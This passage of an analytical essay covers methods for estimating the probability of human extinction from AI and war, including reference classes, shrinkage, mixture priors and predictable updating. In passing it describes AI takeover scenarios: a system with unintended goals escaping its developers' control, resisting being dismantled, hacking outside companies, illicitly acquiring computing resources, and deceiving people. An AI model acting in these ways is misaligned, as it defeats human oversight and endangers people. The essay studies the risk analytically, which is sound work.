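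- **Changing conditions.** Clare argued that world wars became possible only with globalization and modern weapons, so wars from the early nineteenth century are a poor guide to the next one. Grilo replied that the share of people dying in conflicts shows no obvious trend over six centuries. He added that the area nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since 1962.
- **Years or wars.** Clare would count deaths per war, because the years of a long war aren't independent of each other. Grilo answered that the two approaches give almost the same risk under a power law, so this probably matters little.
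- **Theory.** Clare pointed out that research on war gives some theoretical support to the power law, and that he had seen none for the other curves. Grilo replied that a power law has to fail somewhere, since it allows wars that kill eighty billion people.
- **The size of the result.** A risk of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year means one extinction in about sixteen trillion years, more than a thousand times the age of the universe. Clare doubted that anyone could look at nuclear arsenals and current wars and believe this. He also worried that a prior so low would require an absurd amount of evidence to overcome. Grilo replied that people have poor intuitions about rare events and tend to say something between 1% and 99% when they don't understand the mechanism.

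On the last point, Grilo also said that the figure was neither his best guess nor a starting point for formal updating, though he saw some merit in using it as a starting point. This fits poorly with his conclusion that only extraordinary evidence could justify believing that war, AI or pathogens pose a substantial risk of extinction, because a figure that isn't a starting point for updating can't determine how much evidence is required.

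Grilo's best argument against Clare was that, under the power law, the yearly risk could be as high as 0.012% only if a war that killed a tenth of humanity in one year had at least a 15% chance of killing everyone. Clare found this persuasive and suggested that his own estimate might be ten times too high. Grilo noted that cutting that chance from 15% to 1.4% lowers the yearly risk by a factor of more than 300, because wars that kill a tenth of humanity also become rarer on the curves in question.

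### Whether an extreme model should dominate

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to using the median. If ten models of the largest wars each have a 10% chance of being right, and the data barely help to choose between them, the probability of extinction is the arithmetic mean of their ten estimates. Grilo complained that outliers dominate such a mean, but Greenblatt thought they should, because the models that give the highest probabilities of extinction account for nearly all of the risk.

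Grilo agreed that the models are mutually incompatible, so there is a theoretical case for using the mean. But he worried about one extreme model determining the result. His 33 best-fitting curves all gave yearly risks below 10⁻¹³, while the 34th gave 0.022%, which alone raised the mean to 0.00065%. He thought that curve should get far less than equal weight, and cited Karnofsky's formula for discounting extreme estimates. He also noted that medians had beaten means on the forecasting site Metaculus, and that a respected group of forecasters had pooled estimates of nuclear risk by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the rest.

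Those examples concern people judging the same question, so they don't show how to combine rival models. Karnofsky's formula also requires the error to grow in step with the claim, which Grilo doesn't establish for these curves. But he is right to reject equal weights, because the curves come from a software library that includes them for all sorts of purposes, not as theories about war. The median has the same problem. It was exactly zero until Grilo included at least 84 curves, so it depends on how many bounded curves the library happens to contain.

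Grilo conceded that a weighted mean could be reasonable. If the power law has a 1% chance of holding all the way to eight billion deaths, that alone adds 0.00012% a year to the mean, about twenty million times his median. To defend the median as a probability, he would need to give the power law a chance of less than about one in two billion. Grilo has good reasons to doubt the power law, but they can't justify that much certainty. Aaron Clauset, who has studied the statistics of war for two decades, told him that a close fit isn't a reliable guide for such data, and that nobody should treat these extrapolations as accurate. It seems best to conclude that Clare's figure is probably too high, perhaps by a lot, and that the record of war can't show by how much. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a suitably wide range of 0.05% to 2% for an existential catastrophe caused directly by war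 in the next century.

Another commenter suggested applying the method to asteroid deaths over the past 200 years, which would make an impact that kills a billion people look practically impossible. Grilo replied that asteroid deaths in any recorded year were at least seven orders of magnitude short of extinction, whereas war deaths were only two and a half short, so his method was much safer to use for war. A third commenter asked whether deaths in traffic and factory accidents would show that AI, being a machine, couldn't kill everyone. Grilo said no, because advanced AI has more in common with a new species than with a car. He also agreed that a yearly risk as low as 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ would make no sense for AI.

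### A mixture prior, worked through

A mixture prior applies the arithmetic mean to whole distributions instead of single numbers. Suppose the analyst thinks that AI most likely belongs with the ordinary hazards that mammals face, but gives a 10% chance to its belonging with threatening inventions or more capable species. She might use these two components:

| | Mammal component | High-risk component |
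|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.0074% | 3.5% |
| Width (in log-odds) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Weight before the estimate | 90% | 10% |

This prior has a mean probability of 0.84%, nearly all of it from the high-risk component. She then receives the 10% estimate, which has noise of 1.

She first calculates the probability density of a 10% estimate under each component. The gap between the estimate and a component's centre again has an expected standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²). For the mammal component, the gap is 3.18 units and the standard deviation is 1.12, which gives a normal density of 0.0063. For the high-risk component, the gap is 0.49 units and the standard deviation is 1.22, which gives a density of 0.30. The estimate is therefore about 48 times more probable under the high-risk component.

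She multiplies each weight by its density, which gives 0.9 × 0.0063 = 0.0057 and 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030. She then rescales these products to add up to 100%. The mammal component's weight falls from 90% to about 16%.

Finally, she shrinks the estimate within each component by the usual formula. The mean probability is 0.054% under the mammal component and 8.9% under the high-risk one, and the weighted average is 7.5%. That is almost 140 times what she would have got from the mammal component alone, even though she gave the high-risk component a prior weight of only 10%.

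### When the weights shouldn't move

The calculation assumes that her estimate would probably have been much lower if AI belonged with the mammals. That's reasonable for an estimate based on measurements. A thermometer with an error of one degree is very unlikely to show 30 °C in a room at 20 °C.

But her 10% comes from arguments. She may have settled on it after reading Carlsmith and finding his premises plausible, and she might have done the same if AI posed no more danger than a new disease does to mammals. If she would have said 10% in either case, her estimate is no evidence about which component is right, and the weights should stay at 90% and 10%. Her answer is then about 0.9%, whether or not she still updates on the estimate within each component.

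Most real cases lie in between. The next table keeps the same shrinkage within the components and varies only how strongly the estimate favours the high-risk component.

| How many times more probable the estimate is under the high-risk component | That component's new weight | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (she would have said 10% in either case) | 10% | 0.94% |
| 2 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 36% | 3.2% |
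| 48 (the normal model) | 84% | 7.5% |

A ratio of 48 is hard to believe for an estimate based on arguments. It also depends heavily on the assumed noise. If the noise is 2 instead of 1, the ratio drops to about 3 and the final probability to 2.2%. An analyst should therefore choose the ratio directly rather than calculate it with the formula. She can do this by asking how often people like her would find the arguments this persuasive if AI were safe.

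Clare's work on war includes a case in which the weights *should* move. He compared the hypothesis that the risk of great-power war has stayed constant with the hypothesis that it fell after 1945. Setting aside the years since then, he gave constant risk a weight of 65%. The chance of 77 years without a great-power war was 21% if the risk stayed constant and, his figures imply, about 72% if it fell. Updating on the peace reduced the weight of constant risk to 35%. The length of the peace doesn't depend on which arguments Clare found persuasive, so it can be evidence about which hypothesis is right.

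With the weights held at 90% and 10%, the analyst's final distribution has a median of 0.037% and a mean of 0.94%. The high-risk component barely affects the median, just as the power law barely affected Grilo's median.

### Choosing a width

An analyst who uses a single normal prior has to choose its width herself, and a number like 0.5 means little until she turns it into a bet. With a centre of 0.0074%, she is claiming to be 97.5% sure that a better-informed analyst would end up below the following figures:

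- 0.071%, if the width is 0.5
- 0.67%, if the width is 1
- 38%, if the width is 2

Someone who wouldn't bet at 39 to 1 that the better-informed figure is below 0.071% shouldn't use a width of 0.5. She should choose the width before seeing the shrunk result, because it's easy to find a reason for whichever width gives a comfortable answer.

The disagreement between reference classes helps too. The variance of a combined prior has two parts:

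total variance = average variance within the classes + variance between their centres.

People often include only the uncertainty within a class. The record of inventions, for example, gave widths of about 0.6 to 1, but those widths apply only if inventions are the right class. Freitas-Groff's geometric means for his five classes have a standard deviation of about 1.3 in log-odds with equal weights, and about 1.5 with the weights reconstructed above. Someone who can't choose between those classes should therefore use a width of at least 1.3, before adding anything for uncertainty within each class.

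If the candidates are far apart, a wide normal curve is a poor substitute for the mixture because it puts most of its probability between them, where the analyst thought the answer was unlikely to be. The two-component prior above has a total width of 0.96 and an average log-odds equivalent to 0.014%. A single normal prior with that centre and width turns the 10% estimate into a mean probability of 1.1%, compared with 7.5% for the mixture if its weights move.

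No single choice of prior is safe, so she should publish the result under each serious candidate. This table shows those results for the 10% estimate with noise of 1, using the simple formula. The figure for AI researchers assumes that a third of their 5% was for extinction, and the last two rows assume that someone builds superhuman AI.

| Centre of the prior | Width 0.5 | Width 1 | Width 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
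| Grilo's rate for AI, 0.00074% | 0.0051% | 0.091% | 1.6% |
| Typical mammal, 0.0074% | 0.032% | 0.29% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 0.74% | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| AI researchers, adjusted to 1.7% | 2.4% | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Freitas-Groff's arithmetic mean, 3.75% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| Megafauna after humans arrived, 50% | 39% | 25% | 15% |

The highest result is more than 7,000 times the lowest with a width of 0.5, but only about nine times the lowest with a width of 2. If an analyst admits that her prior is wide, the choice of centre therefore affects her answer much less, although the answer then depends mostly on the original 10%.

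The table also shows whether the choice of prior affects a decision. Someone who would pay for a safety measure at any risk above 0.1% should pay for it in every row at a width of 2, and in every row but Grilo's at a width of 1. At a width of 0.5, the mammal-rate row also falls below her threshold, so she has to decide whether she can defend a prior that narrow.

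## Testing a proposed prior, and the case against having one

An analyst who publishes results under several priors will still meet people who defend just one of them, often with great confidence. Once she has checked that their prior concerns the right event and period and avoids double counting, she can ask them four more questions:

- Does the reference class contain the mechanism in dispute?
- Would the same rule have given sensible answers before an earlier change in the world?
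- Can they already predict which way future evidence will move them?
- Did they choose the class before or after seeing its answer?

### The mechanism in dispute

In the usual argument for AI catastrophe, people build a system with goals they didn't intend and then lose control of it. The main reference classes each cover only part of this scenario.

| Class | What it shares with the argument | What is missing |
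|---|---|---|
| Mammal species | A species meets dangers that are new to it | No mammal built the danger itself |
| Past inventions | People build the danger and try to control it | The inventions had no goals |
| More capable species | The newcomer pursues its own ends | The victims had no part in designing it |

The features of AI that a reference class lacks suggest how that class could mislead. A bomb can't stop its owners from dismantling it, as an AI might, so the record of inventions may give too low a figure for AI. People train AI, but mammoths had no part in training the first hunters, so the mammoths' record may give too high a figure.

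A reviewer can test a reference class by imagining its record in two worlds, one where the disputed mechanism is deadly and one where it is harmless. If the record would look the same in both, it can't help settle the dispute. The death tolls of AI incidents since 1982 fail this test. For most of those years no system could escape its developers' control, so the tolls would be low in either world.

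### A trial run in 1930

Suppose an analyst in 1930 had used the mammal extinction rate of 1 in 1,000,000 a year to estimate the chance that weapons would wipe out humanity by 1960. She would have got 0.003%. Humanity survived, so the outcome doesn't count against her estimate.

She would have done much worse if asked about the largest disaster that weapons could cause by 1960. The largest man-made explosion she knew of, in Halifax harbour in 1917, was equivalent to about 3,000 tons of TNT. In 1954 the United States tested a bomb about 5,000 times as powerful. She could not have predicted this from any rate based on mammals. The risk of extinction in 1962 alone was over 300 times the mammal rate, based on the figures used earlier for the Cuban Missile Crisis.

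She could reply that she would have changed her prior in 1945, once the bomb existed. But people estimating the risk from AI systems that nobody has built yet are in the same position as she was in 1930, so a rule that works only after the technology exists is of little use to them.

The record of inventions does better in this test. If she had started with a 10% chance that at least one category of threatening invention would kill everyone, and had then counted five to nine safe categories, she would have given the next category a 1% to 2% chance of killing everyone. That seems a sensible degree of worry about an unknown weapon.

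A trial run should include several alarms that proved serious, such as nuclear weapons, and several that didn't, because testing only on the serious ones will always favour high priors. In the 1960s and 1970s, many serious people feared that overpopulation would soon threaten humanity's survival, and it didn't. The mammal rate would have been a better guide than their arguments. Testing on both kinds of alarm can reveal whether a rule ignores new dangers, but a handful of survivals is too little evidence to tell whether 1% was a better estimate than 0.003%.

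### Predictable updating

In 2023, after GPT-4 had alarmed many people who hadn't previously worried about AI, Carlsmith wrote about what a person's estimate today implies about her future estimates. Contrary to a common belief, a rational person can sometimes predict the direction of her next change of mind. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should expect tomorrow's newspaper to make her surer. She can't go to 100% today, because there is a 1% chance that the newspaper will lower her estimate to zero. Her present probability only has to equal the average of her possible future ones.

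This puts a limit on large increases. Let p be her probability now, and q the chance that it will one day be at least x times as high. The average of her future probabilities is then at least q × x × p. Since this average must equal p,

q ≤ 1/x.

She should never think it more than 50% likely that her estimate will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold.

The limit is very strict for tiny priors. Carlsmith applies it to a figure of 0.00002% from Thorstad, the critic of instrumental convergence. Anyone with that prior must think there is at most a 1-in-10,000 chance that evidence will ever raise their estimate to 0.2%. (Thorstad has since called the figure too generous, and doubts that it makes sense to estimate the risk at all.) The limit is symmetrical, so someone 99.99% sure of doom must be at least 99% sure that their estimate will never drop to 99%.

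Suppose an analyst in 2023 took her prior from the mammal rate, 0.0074% by 2100, and would have moved to 1% on learning that AI agents under test had broken into outside companies. To be consistent, she must have given that news at most a 1-in-135 chance. If she gave it a one-in-ten chance, her prior was too low by her own standards, and she should have raised it before the news came. The same check applies to Grilo, who says an AI disaster that killed a million people in a year would greatly raise his estimate. If it would raise his estimate from 0.00074% to 1%, he has to give that disaster at most a 1-in-1,350 chance.

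Carlsmith found this mistake in his own work. His 5% estimate of catastrophe by 2070 included a 65% chance that people could build the relevant systems, so it implied that he would put the risk at about 8% once he saw such systems. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He thinks he had intuitively treated the danger as unreal because it was far away, even though he had accepted the arguments for it.

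Some people can reasonably expect to become more worried, as Carlsmith shows with an example from Katja Grace of AI Impacts. A boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The passengers therefore have an 80% chance of seeing no sign and raising their estimate to 10%. Similarly, someone who is unsure whether advanced AI will arrive should expect to worry more as it gets closer. But news that advanced AI was feasible could raise Carlsmith's estimate only from 5.1% to 7.9%, so it can't explain his later figure of more than 10%.

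The method depends on trusting one's future self, and sometimes that trust is misplaced. A person with a phobia of flying knows she'll think a crash is likely once she is on board, but she shouldn't raise her estimate now. Carlsmith also warns against treating every revision as a failure of logic. Someone asked for the chance that the next president will be a potato might say 1 in 10⁵⁰ and then, a second later, 1 in 10⁴⁰, without having received astonishing evidence in between. People don't have precise probabilities for such questions. When an old figure was wrong, Carlsmith advises them to say "oops" and replace it.

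The limit also does not show that low priors are wrong. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* (From the New World) disputes the common intuition that a disaster with a precedent implies at least a 1% or 5% chance of an unprecedented one that is orders of magnitude larger. Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, on his blog Reflective Altruism, makes a related objection to people who defend an implausible claim by assigning it a modest probability, such as 1%, without offering substantial new evidence. A person can consistently hold a very low prior if she expects nothing to move her far from it.

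### Choosing the class after seeing its answer

The serious part of the complaint about "reference-class tennis" is that people who argue about AI risk often know roughly what number each reference class will give before they pick one. A sceptic picks mammals, a worrier picks mammoths, and each would probably have rejected their own class if it had given the other's number.

The optimizer's curse also applies to priors, because picking the lowest or highest class can distort the prior a good deal even when every class is defensible. The centres of Freitas-Groff's five classes have a standard deviation of about 1.3 in log-odds. If centres like these came from a normal distribution, the lowest of five would fall about 1.5 units below the average, which lowers the odds by a factor of about thirty.

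Yudkowsky has a different worry about the outside view, the practice of forecasting from similar past cases. His post "'Outside View!' as Conversation-Halter", as Freitas-Groff describes it, objects to people using the outside view to end an argument. Defenders of the outside view often say that it works even when it feels wrong. Someone who accepts this can dismiss any objection, however specific, as a feeling that the method is supposed to overrule.

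Freitas-Groff replies that a reference class should start the conversation. He cites the forecasting researchers Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, who report that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it. His reply defends analysts who go on to adjust, but not those who name a base rate, refuse to discuss whether AI differs from the past cases, and present this as humility.

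A reviewer can ask for a list of the classes that the proposer considered, with the result for each. She can also ask whether the proposer would have kept the chosen class if it had given 30% instead of 0.01%. This matters because, for example, the count of extinct human relatives gives 5.6% or 94% depending on a definition that an analyst could easily choose after calculating both figures.

### How Robins got from 37.5% to 3.4%, and then to 17.4%

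Liam Robins, who studied mathematics at George Washington University, has published his working in unusual detail. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, assigned probabilities to eleven claims that could each provide a way out of doom, such as "AGI isn't coming soon". Liron Shapira, who hosts the *Doom Debates* programme, had drawn up the list. In the corrected version of the article, the claims gave a 37.5% chance that AI would doom humanity by 2040. Robins then multiplied this by three discount factors and got 3.38%. (The first version had 30.63% and 2.76%, with the same factors.)

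He called the three numbers Bayes factors (likelihood ratios), which multiply odds, but he applied them to a probability. Multiplying the odds equivalent to a 37.5% probability by their product, 0.09, gives a probability of 5.1%.

As he used them, the factors shrink a probability toward an unstated prior of 0%. Multiplying a probability by 0.2 is the same as averaging it with 0%, with an 80% weight on the 0%. Together, the three factors give that prior a weight of 91%.

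| Consideration | Factor in 2025 | Equivalent weight on 0% | Treatment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past predictions of doom have all failed | 0.75 | 25% | Dropped |
| Superforecasters think the risk is tiny | 0.2 | 80% | 60% weight on a prior of 0.88% |
| AI developers and officials seem unworried | 0.6 | 40% | Dropped |

His estimate began to move soon after he published it. Shapira, in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, reports that Robins went from 3% to 8% during a single debate. The episode's show notes place the jump after a discussion of the three factors, when he revised them. A year later, Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, raised his inside estimate to 42.22% and replaced the factors with a plain weighted average:

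0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%.

Most of the increase came from the change of method, as he says. If he had applied the new method to the old 37.5%, he would have got 15.5%.

Robins gives two reasons for dropping failed predictions of doom as a factor. The first is that people could never have observed a past extinction, so survival isn't evidence of safety, but Thomas has argued convincingly against this kind of reasoning. The second, which is better, is that most prophets of doom were cranks or religious zealots, whereas the current warnings come from leading researchers in the field. Robins proposes a narrower class, innovations that leading experts in the field said might cause human extinction, and finds only one member besides AI, nuclear weapons. But one survival is too little data to supply much of a prior. With the Beta(0.5, 0.5) starting distribution used earlier for inventions,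 it gives a 25% chance of extinction, nearly all of it from the starting distribution.

In 2025 he used the 0.12% figure from the adversarial collaboration, which was the median for a group of sceptics and doesn't represent superforecasters in general. His new figure, 0.88%, comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey in May and June 2026. It is the superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. This event also differs from doom, because it includes disasters from which humanity would recover and excludes a loss of control in which few people die.

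He says he reduced the superforecasters' weight from 80% to 60%, partly because of their poor record on AI progress. In log-odds, though, their influence hardly changed. His earlier factor of 0.2 moved his 37.5% estimate about 32% of the way to their 0.12%, and the new average moves his 42.22% about 28% of the way to their 0.88%. If he had applied the 60% weight to log-odds, he would have got 4.9%. He acknowledges that both the weight and the linear average are largely arbitrary choices.

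**Unworried insiders.** This is the only one of the three that looks like a proper likelihood ratio, since insiders are more likely to be calm if AI is safe. But if their calm lowers the odds of doom, their alarm must raise those odds. Suppose insiders would stay calm 80% of the time if AI were safe. A factor of 0.6 means they would stay calm 48% of the time if it were dangerous. They would then raise the alarm 52% of the time in the dangerous case and 20% in the safe one, so an alarm should multiply the odds by 2.6.

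By 2026 Robins could cite such an alarm, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for government help in pacing the technology. He had also decided that insiders' earlier calm meant little, because they can overlook a danger or feel that competition forces them to continue. Dropping the factor is consistent with this if he also gives the alarm little weight.

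The 2025 estimate does badly on two of the four questions. Robins wrote in 2026 that he had cut the inside estimate because it seemed far too high. Before the original calculation he had believed the answer was between 1% and 5%, and he admitted that landing in the middle of this range was a warning sign of confirmation bias. His estimate also rose by a factor of 5.2 in a year, and in 2025 he should have given a rise that large at most a 19% chance. He may have been unlucky, but it seems more likely that 3.38% was never his settled view. The 2026 version is easier to criticize because it states the prior and its weight openly, which is an improvement whether or not 17% is closer to the truth.

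### Why unclear risks keep their place

Robins could revise his estimate so easily because he had little firm evidence to constrain it. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Ben Garfinkel explains why people tend to rank risks of this kind highest.

He imagines someone who hears about several dangers that might end humanity and gives each a 10% chance of being a major threat. If she could study one of them thoroughly, she would have a 90% chance of finding that it isn't a major threat. She can do this for climate change, which has tested models and precise concepts such as temperature. For misaligned AI, she has to rely on loose analogies, vague terms such as "intelligence", and the behaviour of current systems, which may differ greatly from future ones. So her worry about climate change will probably fall while her worry about AI stays the same.

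In the comments, Garfinkel suggests that the list of initially plausible threats might be nuclear war, misaligned AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change and overpopulation. Suppose the cases are independent and researchers could settle all of them except AI. They would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of ruling out the other five, which would leave AI as the greatest remaining worry even though nobody had learned anything about it.

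Garfinkel thinks it is rational to worry most about AI in that situation. The person expects to become less worried if she ever gets clarity, but she can't lower her estimate in advance, because a 90% chance of falling to zero and a 10% chance of rising to certainty still average 10%. So if she has already allowed for the fact that most alarms fade, it is no reason to cut her estimate further.

*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies the optimizer's curse to existential risks. It considers estimates that still contain uncorrected error, whereas Garfinkel assumes that a person's 10% estimate is already a fair summary of what they know. An analyst should shrink the estimates titotal describes, but shrinking Garfinkel's 10% would apply the same correction twice.

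Much therefore depends on the 10% starting figure. One commenter argued that about 99% of the things that provoke an "oh, maybe" reaction turn out not to be serious threats. If study would lower the estimates for those to 1% and raise the rest to 100%, the starting figure should be about 2%. Garfinkel answered that he meant only the most plausible threats, and that fears about honeybee collapse, for example, should start below 1%. Another commenter thought 50% might be reasonable for any technology more powerful than humans. Garfinkel starts low and wants arguments to move him up, but he says it is unclear how anyone should choose a prior here, or even exactly what "prior" means.

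### No class, no theory, no track record

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard these estimates. They see only three ways for a forecaster to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think all three fail for AI existential risk.

A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past cases, as a car insurer does. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no choice of reference class is ever clearly correct, and that AI extinction differs from other forecasting problems in degree. No country had left the euro as of 2015, but Tetlock could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. They think extinction from AI is much further from any precedent. In their view, animal extinctions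 and industrial accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also deduce the probability from a theory. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones, and can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

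That leaves the forecaster's judgment, which people might trust if she had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why no record could be good enough. One forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. A second does the same but never goes below 1%, so she can overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and the second forecaster's accuracy score is barely worse even on those questions.

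With the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, her average loss per question is around 0.01², or 1 in 10,000. Random variation in the scores is so much larger that it would take about a hundred million questions to show reliably which forecaster was better. With the Brier score, another common measure, it would take about a trillion.

They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that happens, which encourages her to report a probability from the upper part of her range.

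They add that such scores reward her for reporting the mean of her range, though the median may be closer to what people think of as her true belief. This point is weaker than the others, because anyone who has to act on a single probability needs the mean.

Their conclusion is specifically about policy. They think a state that limits people's freedom must give reasons the public can examine, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict AI development. They prefer policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. A reader replied that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and that such policies should be good ones in that case too. That seems right. Governments can reasonably ask for more justification from people who propose restrictions, but this principle concerns the use of power and isn't evidence that the risk is low.

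Another reader pointed out that AI risk has no baseline as clear as the one for asteroids. Scientists can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it, but AI companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. An analyst therefore has to say how much safety work her 10% assumes, and anyone offering her a prior has to say how much the prior assumes.

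### Probabilities for events that happen once

Scott Alexander has spent years defending probabilities for events that don't repeat. His Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* addresses the objection that probability only applies to well-behaved cases, such as drawing a ball from an urn of 400 white and 600 black balls. The contested cases include a landing on Mars before 2050 and the destruction of humanity by AI this century. Alexander answers that a probability doesn't describe how much information a person has, and doesn't have to.

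Someone knows that one urn is half white but doesn't know the mixture of white and black balls in a second. If she has no reason to favour either colour, she should accept the same bets on the first draw from each urn. Ten white balls in a row, each returned after the draw, should change her estimate of the share of white balls a lot for the second urn and not at all for the first. In shrinkage terms, her priors for the two urns have the same centre but different widths.

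This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such probabilities are meaningless, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that, and they say they largely agree with Alexander on the principle. They object that the numbers for AI are unreliable and unjustified, and that policymakers will treat them as something better. Even if a person can reasonably hold a probability of 10%, that doesn't by itself justify a government acting on it.

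### When the description fixes the number

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) argues, on more technical grounds, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, even for a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. In the paper's terms, a probability is canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks agree on it, given the evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact qualifies because routine observations move everyone's estimates toward the same figure.

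Such a reasoner could start by giving simpler theories a higher prior, measuring a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Each additional bit halves the prior. But the length depends on the programming language. A theory that ends in doom may be shorter than a theory of successful regulation in a language built around goals that go wrong, but longer in another language.

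The effect can be very large. Moving from the mammal rate of 0.0074% to 10% multiplies the odds by about 1,500. That corresponds to fewer than eleven bits, while two characters of text usually take up sixteen.

The essay argues that evidence can't correct a bad prior here as it normally would, because the history of AI so far fits the doom theory and the safety theory equally well, which keeps the likelihood ratio between them close to 1. New events may even increase disagreement. If an AI system found many unknown security flaws, one person might conclude that its abilities had exceeded human control, while another might welcome a warning that would bring regulation sooner.

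The essay also finds a problem in the definition of the event. No simulation of finite length can confirm a "permanent" loss of humanity's potential, because "permanent" means that recovery never happens.

This second problem is fairly easy to avoid. An analyst can ask about a definite event that somebody could in principle check, such as the human population falling below 5,000 by 2100, although that event leaves out part of what people mean by existential catastrophe.

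The argument about evidence holds only for theories that make the same predictions about everything observed so far. One reader objected that real disputes about AI rest on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, for which the everyday world provides a great deal of evidence. The author answered that data helps only if the rival theories predict different data. That is true, but whether they do depends on the particular theories, and we can't determine it from the mathematics.

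The essay also overreaches when it claims that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged. A theory in which dangerous systems carry a 2% yearly risk of extinction gives humanity about a 1-in-600-million chance of surviving them for a thousand years, so such a record would all but refute it. The essay is much more convincing about the period before such systems exist, which is when people most want an estimate.

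### What would remain of shrinkage

The shrinkage formula shows what happens if these objections succeed completely. If the analyst's arguments are uninformative, the noise σ is infinite, the weight on her estimate is zero, and she is left with her prior. If no reference class is informative either, the prior's width τ is also infinite, and the formula gives no answer.

Few people need to go that far. Suppose two analysts accept the same 10% estimate with noise of 1, but centre their priors on 0.0074% and 5%. Their prior odds differ by a factor of about 700. Shrinkage reduces that factor to 27 if both priors have a width of 1, and to less than four if both have a width of 2. The analysts can therefore narrow their disagreement without agreeing on a prior, as long as they agree on the estimate and its noise. The result is a range of answers, each tied to a stated assumption, which someone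 who rejects a single figure for AI risk could still accept.

The same objections count against precise low figures. Someone who thinks no reference class applies to AI can't cite the mammal rate as a reason for calm.

Several critics would rather people measured something more directly observable. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares the chance of AI extinction with the fatality rate of Covid-19, which researchers could study through hospitalization rates. Comparable measurements for AI would include how often models deceive people under given conditions and how often current safety techniques fail. *Not Even Wrong* objects to combining such findings into a single extinction figure.

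The essay on non-canonical probabilities similarly proposes that people with opposing views agree in advance on an intermediate event and on which way it should move their estimates. One example is an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources on its own.

This is a sensible way to tie estimates to evidence, though progress may be slow. When the participants in the adversarial collaboration looked for events of this kind, one of the best they found would have narrowed a twenty-point gap by only about one point.
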